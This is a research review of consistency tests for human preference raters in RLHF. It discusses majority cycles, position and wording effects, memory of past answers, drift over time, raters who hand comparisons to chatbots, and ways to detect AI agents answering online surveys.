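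Majority cycles are a problem for reward models even if every rater is careful. To match the majorities in the example, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, without ties, a set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They assume that each person has a consistent ranking, so their result is about disagreement between people, not inattention.

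How common such cycles are depends on the population. The researchers simulated random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses and found majority cycles in about 6% of them. They also prove that when at least three people draw their rankings at random from a standard family of models, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The proof assumes a limit on how much stronger one response can be than another, so a long list must contain many close rivals. The result does not apply to a developer comparing four responses, one of them plainly best. In one of the paper's examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so a reward model could still rank the right response first.

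One option is to build cycles into the model. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, add a second term to the usual difference in scores:

$$s(i,j) = (r_i - r_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

Here the r's are ordinary scores, and each v is a list of numbers describing a response. The matrix W makes the second term change sign when the two responses swap places. This term can favor A over B, B over C and C over A even if all three have the same score. With a small language model as its base, the method improved results on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 1.23%. This modest gain doesn't show whether the cycles in the training data came from real preferences or from errors.

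Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, keep the ordinary scores and filter the labels. They trained their reward models on 26 million of an initial 40 million preference pairs. In the large-scale stage, one of their filters keeps a label only if it agrees with a reward model trained on human-verified labels and with either AI judges or another reward model. Although this filter checks one pair at a time, the labels that pass it cannot form a cycle. A reward model's scores always form a ranking, so at least one label in any cycle must disagree with them and fail the filter. This happens whether the cycle came from guessing, a slip or an honest difference of opinion.

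The researchers also tried reversing discarded labels and adding them back to the training data. Reversing any one of the three labels in a cycle turns the cycle into a ranking, but each choice gives a different ranking. The researchers acknowledge that some discarded labels may have been correct and that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences. In the Condorcet example, reversing any of the labels would contradict the preference of two thirds of the population.

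## Changing the wording, order or display of a comparison

Tests based on repeats and cycles compare a rater's choices with each other but don't account for how the interface presented the responses. A developer can also change the presentation on purpose, for example by swapping the two responses, and see whether the rater's choice changes.

### What counts as a frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, extend the theory of choice to include frames, the features of a presentation that should not affect the choice but do. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and a casino table on the front page of a holiday catalogue. In their theory, a person's choice depends on both the choice set S and the frame f, rather than on S alone as in the standard theory.

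Take a rater who always clicks on the left response. If c(S, f) is her choice, and the screen shows the white lie (A) and the honest advice (B), then

$$c(\{A,B\},\ A \text{ on the left}) = A, \qquad c(\{A,B\},\ B \text{ on the left}) = B$$

Anyone who knows the positions can predict the rater's every click. Without them, a developer sees only that the rater sometimes picks A and sometimes B, as a guesser would. Salant and Rubinstein show that if nobody observes the frames, framing can account for any pattern of which options a person sometimes picks. So an interface that shuffles the positions also has to record them in the dataset.

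They warn, however, that some information accompanying a choice is relevant to it. A matchmaker who picks one man for Anna and a different man for Beth has not contradicted herself, because each match is a different outcome.

Developers also write rating guidelines to change raters' answers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers, who wrote the labeling instructions and answered raters' questions about edge cases, as saying "we are aligning to our preferences". Suppose a developer first asks for the more considerate response to the wedding prompt and later asks for the more honest one. A rater who follows the guidelines may switch from A to B, while one who ignores them will give the same answer both times. A consistency test that overlooked the change in guidelines would flag the rater who switched, even though that rater was the one following them.

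A change of wording is a frame only if the developer means the same thing by both versions. Similarly, a change to the display is a frame only if it gives the rater nothing new and relevant to consider. Moving a response from left to right meets this condition, but adding links to its sources does not.

### Swapping left and right

Suppose a developer repeats 100 comparisons for the rater who always clicks left. If every response stays on its original side, she agrees with herself 100% of the time and looks careful. If the developer swaps the sides in every pair, she agrees with herself 0% of the time. If the developer swaps the sides in half the pairs, she agrees with herself 50% of the time, about the same as a rater who guesses at random.

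The way to tell them apart is to swap a random half and calculate agreement separately for the two halves:

| Rater | Sides kept | Sides swapped | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and steady | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always clicks left | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Clicks left on 40% of comparisons, careful on the rest | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Let K be her agreement when the sides stay the same and W her agreement when they swap. If she treats each comparison the same way both times, then

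$$\begin{aligned}
\text{share decided by side} &= K - W\\
\text{share decided by the responses} &= K + W - 1\\
\text{share effectively random} &= 2(1-K)
\end{aligned}$$

For the rater in the bottom row, these shares are 40%, 60% and zero. The random share still includes both guessing and wavering, which a swap can't separate. The calculation also understates a habit that comes and goes. If she clicks left out of habit 40% of the time, independently on each occasion, K is 76% and W is 60%, so the difference is only 16 points.

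A developer who shuffles the sides can find many such raters without repeating any comparisons, by counting how often each rater clicks left. A rater who clicks left automatically on 10% of comparisons and judges the rest carefully will click left about 55% of the time. Over 1,000 ordinary comparisons, that is more than three standard errors above 50%. With 50 kept and 50 swapped repeats, the same habit produces a ten-point gap between K and W. That gap is only about one standard error if the rater is otherwise as inconsistent as the people who rejudged ChatGPT's answers after three days.

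But the count misses raters whose favored side varies. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who goes down a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last one if none is. A rater like this clicks left when both responses are acceptable and right when neither is. If those two kinds of pair are equally common, her clicks can split evenly between the sides. A swap test detects this rater because, on both kinds of pair, she picks a different response when the two are swapped.

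A total across raters can hide even more, including individual raters' preferences for one side. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomized positions, people chose the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. That would happen if nobody favored a side, but also if raters who favored the left and raters who favored the right balanced out. The three AI judges in the same study all favored the second response, with one choosing it more than 60% of the time.

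Tests on AI judges show why it matters to repeat comparisons in both the same order and the reverse order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When they had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the set-up. A judge choosing at random would do so 50% of the time, so the highest rate could come from a strong position bias or from randomness. Repeating the comparisons in the same order would distinguish these. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) did this with AI judges of edited videos. Their verdicts shifted sharply with the order of the videos, but repeated runs in one order agreed closely, which suggests position bias rather than randomness.

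### What a swap does in Lim's model

In the March 2024 abstract of *Choice and Attention Across Time*, Lim writes that the framework "extends to framing". One simple way to add frames to the 2023 version is to let default attention depend on the frame f as well as the choice set S, so that Γ(S) becomes Γ(S, f). The application to raters below uses this assumption, which may differ from Lim's own extension.

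Suppose a rater by default considers only the response on the left. Response A is on the left at first, so she picks it. After A and B swap places, she considers B because it is now on the left, and A because she has chosen it before. She picks the better of the two. If that is B, she will keep picking B even when A returns to the left.

In the model, swapping the sides can therefore correct an oversight, which an unchanged repeat cannot, so the developer has a reason to trust the later label. Showing the pair three times with alternating sides would also distinguish this rater from someone who clicks left out of habit. She changes her answer at most once, while the left-clicker always switches and then switches back, and a guesser does so a quarter of the time. These results depend on her still considering a response she chose earlier.

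### Two wordings of the same request

Ghafouri and colleagues used the 100-point harm scores in PluriHarms to test whether scores depend on wording. They searched for similar prompts that the same person had scored and found seven pairs, which gave 673 pairs of scores from 100 raters. They judged three of the seven pairs to be equivalent. On those three, 47 of 281 pairs of scores (16.7%) were more than 30 points apart:

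| Topic | First prompt | Second prompt | Mean scores | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Raise reactivity rapidly, ignoring alarms | Maximize power, suppressing automatic shutdown | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Security research | How a researcher finds an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them" | The same question from someone studying penetration testing | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
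| Goldman Sachs | The most common degrees among senior executives | Where the chief executive went to college, and in what subject | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The researchers used a language model to measure how close prompts were in meaning, and they kept pairs with a similarity of at least 0.70, where identical texts have a similarity of 1. They had used 0.90 for PRISM, but PluriHarms contains no pairs above 0.80. Prompts that meet the lower threshold aren't necessarily equivalent. The researchers judged that four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as the age of the children that a prompt targets.

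The paper's larger figure, that 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent, includes every gap of at least 15 points on all seven pairs, 240 in total. Under the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of those gaps ran in the direction the researchers expected. In these cases the rater had noticed a real difference and scored it accordingly. The 16.7% figure is therefore the better measure of sensitivity to wording.

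Even the three "equivalent" pairs are debatable, and only one researcher classified them. As a group, raters scored the first reactor prompt 15 points higher than the second. They may all have reacted to alarming words, or they may have thought that raising reactivity rapidly sounds more like sabotage than maximizing power does. In the security pair, only one prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses, and the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a meaningful difference in a pair about self-injury. The Goldman Sachs prompts contain different questions and are similar mainly because both are harmless. Their scores are also near the bottom of the scale, which leaves less room for large gaps.

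The analysis also lacks a baseline. PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so we can't tell how many of the 47 large gaps would have appeared if the wording had stayed the same. Some probably would have, given how far apart some of PRISM's repeated scores were. The security pair looks especially like noise, because the average hardly moved even though more than a fifth of raters changed their scores by over 30 points. As with positions, a developer could get a baseline by repeating some items word for word and rewording others. Only the extra disagreement on the reworded items would count as a framing effect.

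The researchers also surveyed 15 people, who scored two reworded pairs. The average score shifted significantly on one pair (p = 0.025) but not on the other.

### Changing the question, the guidelines or the display

Experiments that randomly assign people to different interfaces provide stronger evidence. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people compared two paths taken by a vehicle on a grid, where it earns points for collecting coins and reaching a goal. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, but the researchers tried to make them judge the paths by either partial return or regret. Partial return is the number of points earned along the path, and regret is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two standards can disagree because the vehicle may collect more coins on one path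 but be heading the wrong way.

In one experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return and 43 saw its regret, without being told to use it. A control group of 42 saw neither. Both displays moved people's choices toward the displayed standard (p < 0.01). Training people to apply either standard, with ten people in each group, also moved their choices toward it (p < 0.01). When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, only the training in partial return had a significant effect. They suspect that learning to judge by regret and then learning a new game tired people out. Changing only the question had significant effects for some standards and settings but not others.

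Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers removed people who failed checks of comprehension and attention. But the statistical tests compare individual labels, and each person gave dozens, so the p-values probably overstate the certainty. The task is also very different from comparing two answers about a wedding. One finding still carries over. People who had learned the same goal labeled the same kind of comparison differently because of what the screen or the training emphasized.

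The researchers meant each of these changes to alter the answers, so the changes are closer to guidelines than to pure frames. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. Changing only the question had mixed results, which suggests that a developer can't assume a line of new wording will change how people judge.

For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had the same people label three sets of comparisons between AI responses, each with a different amount of help. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when raters also had guidelines and a description of what the user wanted, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI models. The sets contained different comparisons, so the experiment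 doesn't show how many labels the extra help would have changed. But if a developer repeated old comparisons after introducing such tools, some of the disagreement would come from raters correcting their earlier answers.

### Whether framing effects are a form of inattention

A rater may respond to a frame whether or not she looked at all the information. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, tracked the eye movements of 40 students choosing between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value. The frame was the wording of the sure option. For example, out of 60 points, a student might be offered the chance to "keep 15 points" or the equivalent "lose 45 points". In half of the blocks, students had one second to choose.

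| Time allowed | Chose the gamble, "keep" frame | Chose the gamble, "lose" frame | Chose after looking at one option only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 52% | 64% | 11.7% |
| One second | 34% | 64% | 54.4% |

Under time pressure, the effect of the frame grew from 12 percentage points to 30. Students who looked at only one option nearly always chose it, and the frame influenced which one they looked at first. With one second to choose, they looked first at the gamble 32% of the time in the "keep" frame and 60% in the "lose" frame. This resembles raters reading only part of a comparison.

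Partial viewing explains only part of the framing effect. With unlimited time, students saw only one option on 11.7% of trials, and the share of first looks that went to the gamble differed by 16 points between the frames. If students simply chose the option they had seen on those trials, that would account for about 2 points of the 12-point effect. The same calculation accounts for about 15 of the 30 points under time pressure. The estimate is rough, because first looks on those trials may have been unusual, but it suggests that much of the effect came from students who had looked at both options. The researchers had also excluded 14 people who too often picked the clearly worse option on catch trials, which work like golden questions. Students could therefore pass an attention check, take as long as they liked and still respond to the frame.

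A rater who fails a swap or rewording test may have rushed or may have read every word. Running the test again with more time for each comparison can help show which. If the gap between K and W shrinks, hurried reading was probably part of the cause. If the gap grows, the result is harder to interpret. Roberts and colleagues note that time pressure has increased framing effects in studies that used pictures but reduced them in some that relied more on text, and raters mostly read text.

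### A frame that never changes

All of these tests need at least two versions of the presentation. If every comparison uses the same frame, that frame can bias the labels without producing any inconsistency.

Suppose an interface always puts response A on the left, 20% of labels are automatic clicks on the left, and 73% of the careful labels favor response B. B then wins 58% of the time, and the gap between the reward model's scores for B and A falls from 1 to 0.34. If the interface shuffled the sides, B would win 68% of the time and the gap would be 0.77. The fixed layout shrinks the gap more, even though the left-clickers show perfect test-retest agreement under it.

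If developers always ask which response is "more helpful", they can't find out which raters would have chosen differently if asked which gave better advice. Lambert lists as an open question whether developers can measure a user interface's effect in the data. They can't if all the labels come from one interface. By randomly assigning raters to two versions, they could measure an average effect without repeating any comparisons, but only for features they think to vary.

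A swap test won't detect a rater who is drawn to features of the response itself, such as headings and bullet points, because they move with the response when it changes sides. To detect this, the developer would have to show the same text with and without the formatting, and would first have to decide whether good formatting is part of what makes a response better.

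## Whether raters remember past choices and whether later labels are better

Lim's reason for trusting a rater's later label depends on two assumptions: that once the rater has chosen a response, she considers it whenever it appears again, and that her preferences don't change in the meantime. Both seem reasonable for someone who switches from one tablet to another, since she is unlikely to have forgotten the old one, but they are less obvious for someone who picked a response two hundred comparisons ago.

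### Noticing a swapped response

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) gave 50 online workers an ordinary rating task with a hidden swap. Each worker read 20 prompts, each with two AI responses, and picked the better response. For ten of the 20 choices, the next page was headed "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written justification. Four of these ten pages showed the response the worker had just rejected. It appeared less than a second after the choice, without the other response for comparison.

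Workers objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and all 18 objections came from eleven people. Another nine people did not object during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a swap choice blindness. They first showed it with photographs of faces, where people missed 87% of swaps.

Wu used language models to sort the justifications by the response they drew on, and then had the results checked by hand:

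| Content of the justification | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen response | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the response the worker had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Among the 111 justifications that contained details but no objection, 62% drew on the response no longer on the screen. One person praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which appeared only in the response they had chosen. Many workers who missed the swap, or noticed it and kept quiet, therefore still remembered something about their choice.

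The experiment doesn't test Lim's assumption directly. That assumption concerns a response that is on the screen again, and a rater can consider such a response without remembering that she once chose it. Wu's workers had to notice that a response was missing. The swap also affected only the justification page, so 91% is not a rate of wrong labels. (Wu studied reversed labels in separate experiments on reward models.)

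The result weakens the reasoning behind the assumption. In Lim's examples, people pay attention to a past choice because they know it from experience. If a rater can't tell which response she picked a second ago, that choice is unlikely to direct her attention an hour later.

The workers may also have had little to remember, because many of their choices were probably guesses or close calls. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the choices concerned their own moral and political views. Raters may likewise keep better track of choices they care about.

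A more direct test would have half the raters compare B (the honest advice) with C (the expensive gift), while the other half compared an unrelated pair. All raters would then compare A (the white lie) with B and answer a question about what B advised. If raters pay more attention to responses they chose before, those who had already chosen B should answer correctly more often. Even this would not show that they had read every response in full, because a rater who chose A without reading its last paragraph could consider A every time it appeared again and never learn about the invented business trip.

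### Remembering an answer and repeating it

In a repeat test, good memory is a problem. A rater who recognizes a comparison may give her old answer again in order to be consistent, and the developer will count a match although she has not judged the responses a second time. Suppose she does this on a share m of the repeats and judges the rest afresh. The developer's estimate of η(1 − δ), her attention rate reduced by her instability, then becomes

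$$2P(\text{match})-1 = m + (1-m)\,\eta(1-\delta)$$

If m is 0.17, a rater whose true value is 0 appears to have a value of 0.17, and one whose true value is 0.6 appears to have 0.67. Memory therefore inflates the values of careless raters the most, if they remember as often as careful raters do. They may remember less often, because someone who clicks without reading may not recognize a repeated item.

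The value of 0.17 comes from survey research. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, asked people to reproduce an answer they had given about 20 minutes and 127 questions earlier, and 60% did so correctly. Some of them would have been right without remembering, because their opinion hadn't changed or they guessed well. Survey researchers therefore compare people who say they remember with people who say they don't, and attribute the difference in accuracy to memory. Schwarz and colleagues estimated the memory effect at 17%. This is only a rough guide to m, because the researchers asked people to recall their answers, and nobody asks raters to do that.

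People are less likely to remember their earlier answers after a longer wait. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) cites a 1990 study by van Meurs and Saris in which about 70% of people reproduced their answers after nine minutes and about 40% after two weeks. In Rettig and Struminskaya's own German panel, some people still remembered an answer after four months, but at a much lower rate than in studies within a single survey. They consider the risk of bias low after four months.

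People were also more likely to remember extreme answers. This may partly explain why people who judged ChatGPT's responses again after three days repeated their "much better" verdicts more often than their "slightly better" ones. Another possible reason is that they had firmer views on the clear cases.

However, waiting four months gives the rater time to change her mind. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017) that ratings become less consistent as the gap between repeats grows. Either fading memory or changing judgment could explain this. Of the papers Abercrombie and colleagues reviewed that gave enough information to tell, most repeated items in the same session, so some of the consistency they reported may come from raters remembering their earlier answers.

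What the rater does between a prompt and its repeat also matters. Van Meurs and Saris found that memory effects disappeared after about 24 minutes, or 70 questions, when the questions in between were on similar topics, but took 80 minutes to disappear when they weren't. A developer could therefore hide a repeat of the wedding prompt among other requests for advice about friends. But Schwarz and colleagues saw no decline in memory effects as the gap grew within their survey, and a one-minute task designed to interfere with memory made no difference, so a developer can't count on a short gap being enough.

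### Which of two conflicting labels to keep

Suppose a rater picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Thursday. Which label the developer should keep depends on why she changed her answer:

| Reason for the change | Label to keep |
|---|---|
| She overlooked B on Monday, and choosing it from another pair drew her attention to it | Thursday's |
| She was more tired on Thursday | Monday's |
| She had become better at the task by Thursday | Thursday's |
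| Her standard moved from kindness to honesty | Whichever fits the guidelines |
| Choosing B from another pair made her like it more | Monday's |
| She has no settled preference | Neither |

In Lim's model, a rater can switch to B only by correcting an earlier oversight. But the data would look the same if choosing had changed her preference, because in both cases she switches to B after picking B from another pair. Wu cites evidence that choices can change preferences. In one experiment, people whose choices between faces had been secretly swapped carried the false preference into later choices. In another, secretly reversing people's answers on political issues shifted how they intended to vote. These people came to favor options they had not originally chosen, so greater awareness of a past choice can't explain the change.

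To separate the two explanations, a developer could ask some raters to compare B with C and ask others only to read B and answer a question about it. If the raters had overlooked B, reading it should be enough to make them switch. If choosing B changes what they want, those who chose it should switch more often than those who only read it.

Fatigue and practice call for opposite rules, but neither rule helps much unless the change in accuracy is large. Say that there is a right answer, and that the rater gets it wrong with probability ε₁ on Monday and ε₂ on Thursday, independently. If her two labels conflict, exactly one of them is wrong, and

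$$P(\text{later label right}) = \frac{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2)}{\varepsilon_1(1-\varepsilon_2)+\varepsilon_2(1-\varepsilon_1)}$$

When a rater gives conflicting labels to the same comparison, the later label is right 39% of the time if fatigue has raised her error rate from 10% to 15%, and 61% of the time if practice has lowered it from 15% to 10%. Even a developer who knew whether her accuracy was rising or falling would keep the wrong label in about two conflicts out of five. Collecting a third label would often help more than choosing between the two by when they were given.

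A rater who reverses her label on a repeated comparison may not have made a mistake either time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated score was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. When a rater must choose one of two responses, a shift that small can reverse her label on a close comparison.

### How labels change with time on the task

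There is very little evidence on preference labels themselves. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports a "quality degradation rate" of 0.08 per hour for people choosing between two AI responses. A decline over time is consistent with fatigue, but the group had only five people, and the size of the effect is hard to interpret because the unit is unclear. Studies of other labeling tasks give more detail, mostly about changes over weeks rather than hours.

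*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest decline. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets between March and May. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Hurrying doesn't seem to explain the fall in agreement. The students went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But they sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and agreement dropped most sharply after their speed had leveled off. The researchers suspect that two of the students were labeling without much thought, because their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9 over the project. This is weak evidence, since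 putting the final labels in random order would give runs of about 1.6.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. But the students also spread their work over more days in the later batches, as tests and deadlines approached, so the effects of timing, fatigue and competing demands are hard to separate. The high agreement within a minute could also mean that the students were sitting together, although none of them had access to the others' labels. And falling agreement doesn't show whose labels got worse, or whether any did, because three people who each developed a steady standard of their own would also agree less.

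Practice may improve labels. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark which of 20 techniques of social influence appeared in dialogues. Over four weeks, each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, then the original 30 again. An AI model labeled other dialogues slightly better when its examples used the second labels for those 30 dialogues instead of the first. With 30 examples, it scored 0.536 using the second labels and 0.521 using the first, where 1 means that it picked exactly the same techniques as the annotators.

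This small gain may not reflect better judgment. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up misunderstandings. The same people then made the labels used to test the AI model, before the second round began. The second-round labels might match the test labels better because both were made after those clarifications. The gain also disappeared when the researchers counted a technique as present if two of the five annotators had marked it, instead of three.

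Annotators showed signs of learning, becoming faster and more confident, but their average workload rating also rose from 51 to 61 out of 120. They also changed their answers, keeping only 65% of their technique labels on average. Annotators with relevant expertise were more self-consistent than the others and showed more signs of improvement. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that perfect consistency would have excluded any learning. A developer who penalized every changed label could therefore penalize annotators for improving.

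A rater's standard can also shift without her becoming more or less careful. An interviewee in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) said that a coder's "understanding of the construct will change" as the work proceeds. This may have happened to the labeler in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, who used "annoying" for 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a later day. The items were in random order and the rate was flat within each batch, so a steady buildup of fatigue during each session is unlikely to explain the increase.

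Raters' standards can also shift within minutes. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, the next ones seemed more objective and got lower subjectivity scores. Comparing two responses side by side partly protects against this, because a shift that lowers both scores equally doesn't change which one wins. But if a run of dishonest responses makes a rater care more about honesty, she may switch from A to B on the wedding prompt.

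### Drift that raters share

If one rater becomes stricter and another more lenient, their changes may cancel out in a large dataset, but changes in the same direction do not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful working conditions could produce such a shared change, with raters under sustained strain coming to prefer responses that acknowledge emotions immediately, offer unconditional validation, and delay any advice. Most of the evidence they cite for strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and they acknowledge that direct evidence from preference rating is limited.

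Their argument about averaging holds whatever causes the shift. If p₀ is the usual probability of choosing a response, f is the share of labels made under strain and d is the change that strain causes, the average is

$$\bar p = p_0 + f\,d$$

Suppose 73% of raters normally prefer the honest wedding advice, but strain affects 20% of the labels and makes raters 15 percentage points less likely to choose it in those cases. The overall share falls to 70%, and the gap between the reward model's scores falls from 1 to 0.85. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only make the estimate of that 70% more precise. The shift would remain even if the raters didn't influence one another.

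Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between labels within a group is 0.1. Their labels give about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters.

Only one of the hypothesis's five predictions concerns the raters directly. It is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing content, the more they should prefer validating responses. Testing this requires records that only developers and vendors hold. The other four predictions concern trained models. For instance, strongly validating responses should be concentrated on prompts about trauma or loneliness. These are weaker tests of the cause because a company might deliberately train its model to respond that way. The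 researchers say their case would be weaker if labels stayed stable over time, after accounting for changes in topics, guidelines and the models being rated.

A repeat test could miss this drift entirely, because a rater who is under the same strain both times may make the same choices. To detect it, the developer would have to place one copy of a comparison before a run of distressing prompts and the other after it, then check whether the reversals mostly favor the more validating response.

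### What randomized timing could separate

Developers can randomize the order in which a rater sees comparisons, including golden questions (those with known answers). A rise in errors on the golden questions during each session that disappears after a break would suggest fatigue, while a fall that lasts from one session to the next would suggest practice. The timing of breaks should be random too, because raters who choose their own may stop when they are tired or busy, as the Setswana students perhaps did.

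*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) describes a similar experiment. The researchers expected slips to increase toward the end of a task and mistakes to decrease with practice. They placed three items from a rare category at different points in the sequence and used all six possible orders, so that a hard item would not always come last.

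Randomly varying the time between repeats would help show whether raters remember their earlier choices. If agreement drops between ten minutes and a day but hardly changes over the following weeks, memory probably raised agreement at the shorter gaps. If agreement keeps falling, the raters' judgment may be changing as well. Reversals that tend to favor longer or kinder responses may point to a changed standard, because forgetting an old answer should not by itself favor such responses.

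The developer could look for corrected oversights by asking every rater to compare A with B twice. Between the two comparisons, a random half of the raters would compare B with C, and the other half would compare an unrelated pair. Under Lim's model, only raters who saw B in between can switch from A to B. Any switches in the other group must come from something else, such as noise or fatigue, and provide a baseline. The analysis should include everyone who was asked to compare B with C, even those who picked C, because raters who picked B may have liked it better from the start.

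These experiments need many labels. Detecting a rise in errors from 10% to 15% takes roughly 680 golden questions early in sessions and 680 late, at 5% significance and 80% power. With 100 raters, that is about 14 questions each, enough to estimate an average effect but not to identify which raters are tiring. Golden questions are also easy by design, so a tired rater may keep answering them correctly while skimming the close comparisons.

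## Inattentive raters who pass and attentive raters who fail

A rater who always picks the longer response, without reading either, would get a perfect score on the repeat, swap and cycle tests. She gives the same answer when a comparison is repeated and when the two responses swap sides. Her choices can't form a cycle, because length puts any set of responses in order.

### Rules that need no reading

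Golden questions can catch a rater who always picks the longer response, depending on how often the longer response is right. If it is right in 80% of the questions, she scores 80%, the same as someone who judges 60% of comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. If the developer chooses questions so that the shorter response is right half the time, she scores 50%, the same as someone who guesses every time. But the developer has to think of the rule first, and a set of questions balanced for length may still pass a rater who always picks the response with more headings.

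Ordinary labels also contain some evidence. Suppose raters doing the same kind of work pick the longer response 60% of the time on average. A rater who picks it 98% of the time stands out, but one who picks it 75% of the time is harder to judge. She might choose by length alone in three comparisons out of eight and judge the rest like everyone else, or she might read everything and value detail more than her colleagues.

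A rater who reads carefully but applies a different standard from the one the developer intended is even harder to find. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency checks can't detect her, because her labels reflect real and stable preferences about something else. They suggest interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and testing for differential item functioning, which means comparing groups who answer most related questions alike to find the questions on which they differ. Asking raters for a one-sentence reason on a few comparisons would be cheaper than interviewing them. Someone who hadn't read the responses would struggle to give a reason unless she used a chatbot to write it.

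### Raters who ask a chatbot

A rater can also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. Her labels would be about as consistent as the chatbot's. The AI judges in published tests produced cycles in roughly 5% to 15% of triads, compared with 25% for a guesser, so she could easily look like a careful person. She should also do well on golden questions, since a chatbot will usually get an obvious comparison right. A swap test might catch her, because some AI judges strongly favor the response in one position.

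The best evidence on how often crowd workers use AI to answer studies comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They collected donated chat histories from 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly and matched them to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026 on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for online studies. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT to help answer at least one study, but it contributed to only 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable rise over time. In a separate survey, 11% of the 504 workers asked directly said they had ever used AI on a study.

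The 21 heaviest users, 5% of the workers, made 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, compared with about 7 for each of the other workers.

Asking people to choose between buttons does not stop them from using AI. About 53% of the assisted submissions included AI help with a choice, a rating or some other fixed-format answer, and 55% included help with something subjective, such as an attitude or an evaluation. Prolific's optional detector for AI-written answers checks only open-ended questions. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, about the same rate as for the rest. They also paid for all 60 decided cases in which the instructions clearly banned AI.

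The true figure for rating work could be higher or lower than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues studied only weekly ChatGPT users, which probably raises the estimate, but three quarters of those users also used other chatbots, whose histories weren't collected. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in longer and better-paid submissions, and comparing long responses can take more time and pay better. The study also doesn't cover the professional raters that developers hire through vendors.

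Some much higher figures measure other things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, and 44% said they had observed AI use in their crowdsourced data, but a researcher who had seen a single case could say this. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Many of them may have been using AI, though a person might also copy a question into a translator.

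### Automated respondents

An AI agent can complete a whole study without a person reading any of it. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that gave coherent answers and passed the study's attention check. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent respondent is human.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 possible detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests worked well. Fewer than 2% of the people failed each one, while more than 40% of the commercial agents did. The other seven, including the attention check, each either caught fewer than 5% of the agents or flagged more than 16% of the people.

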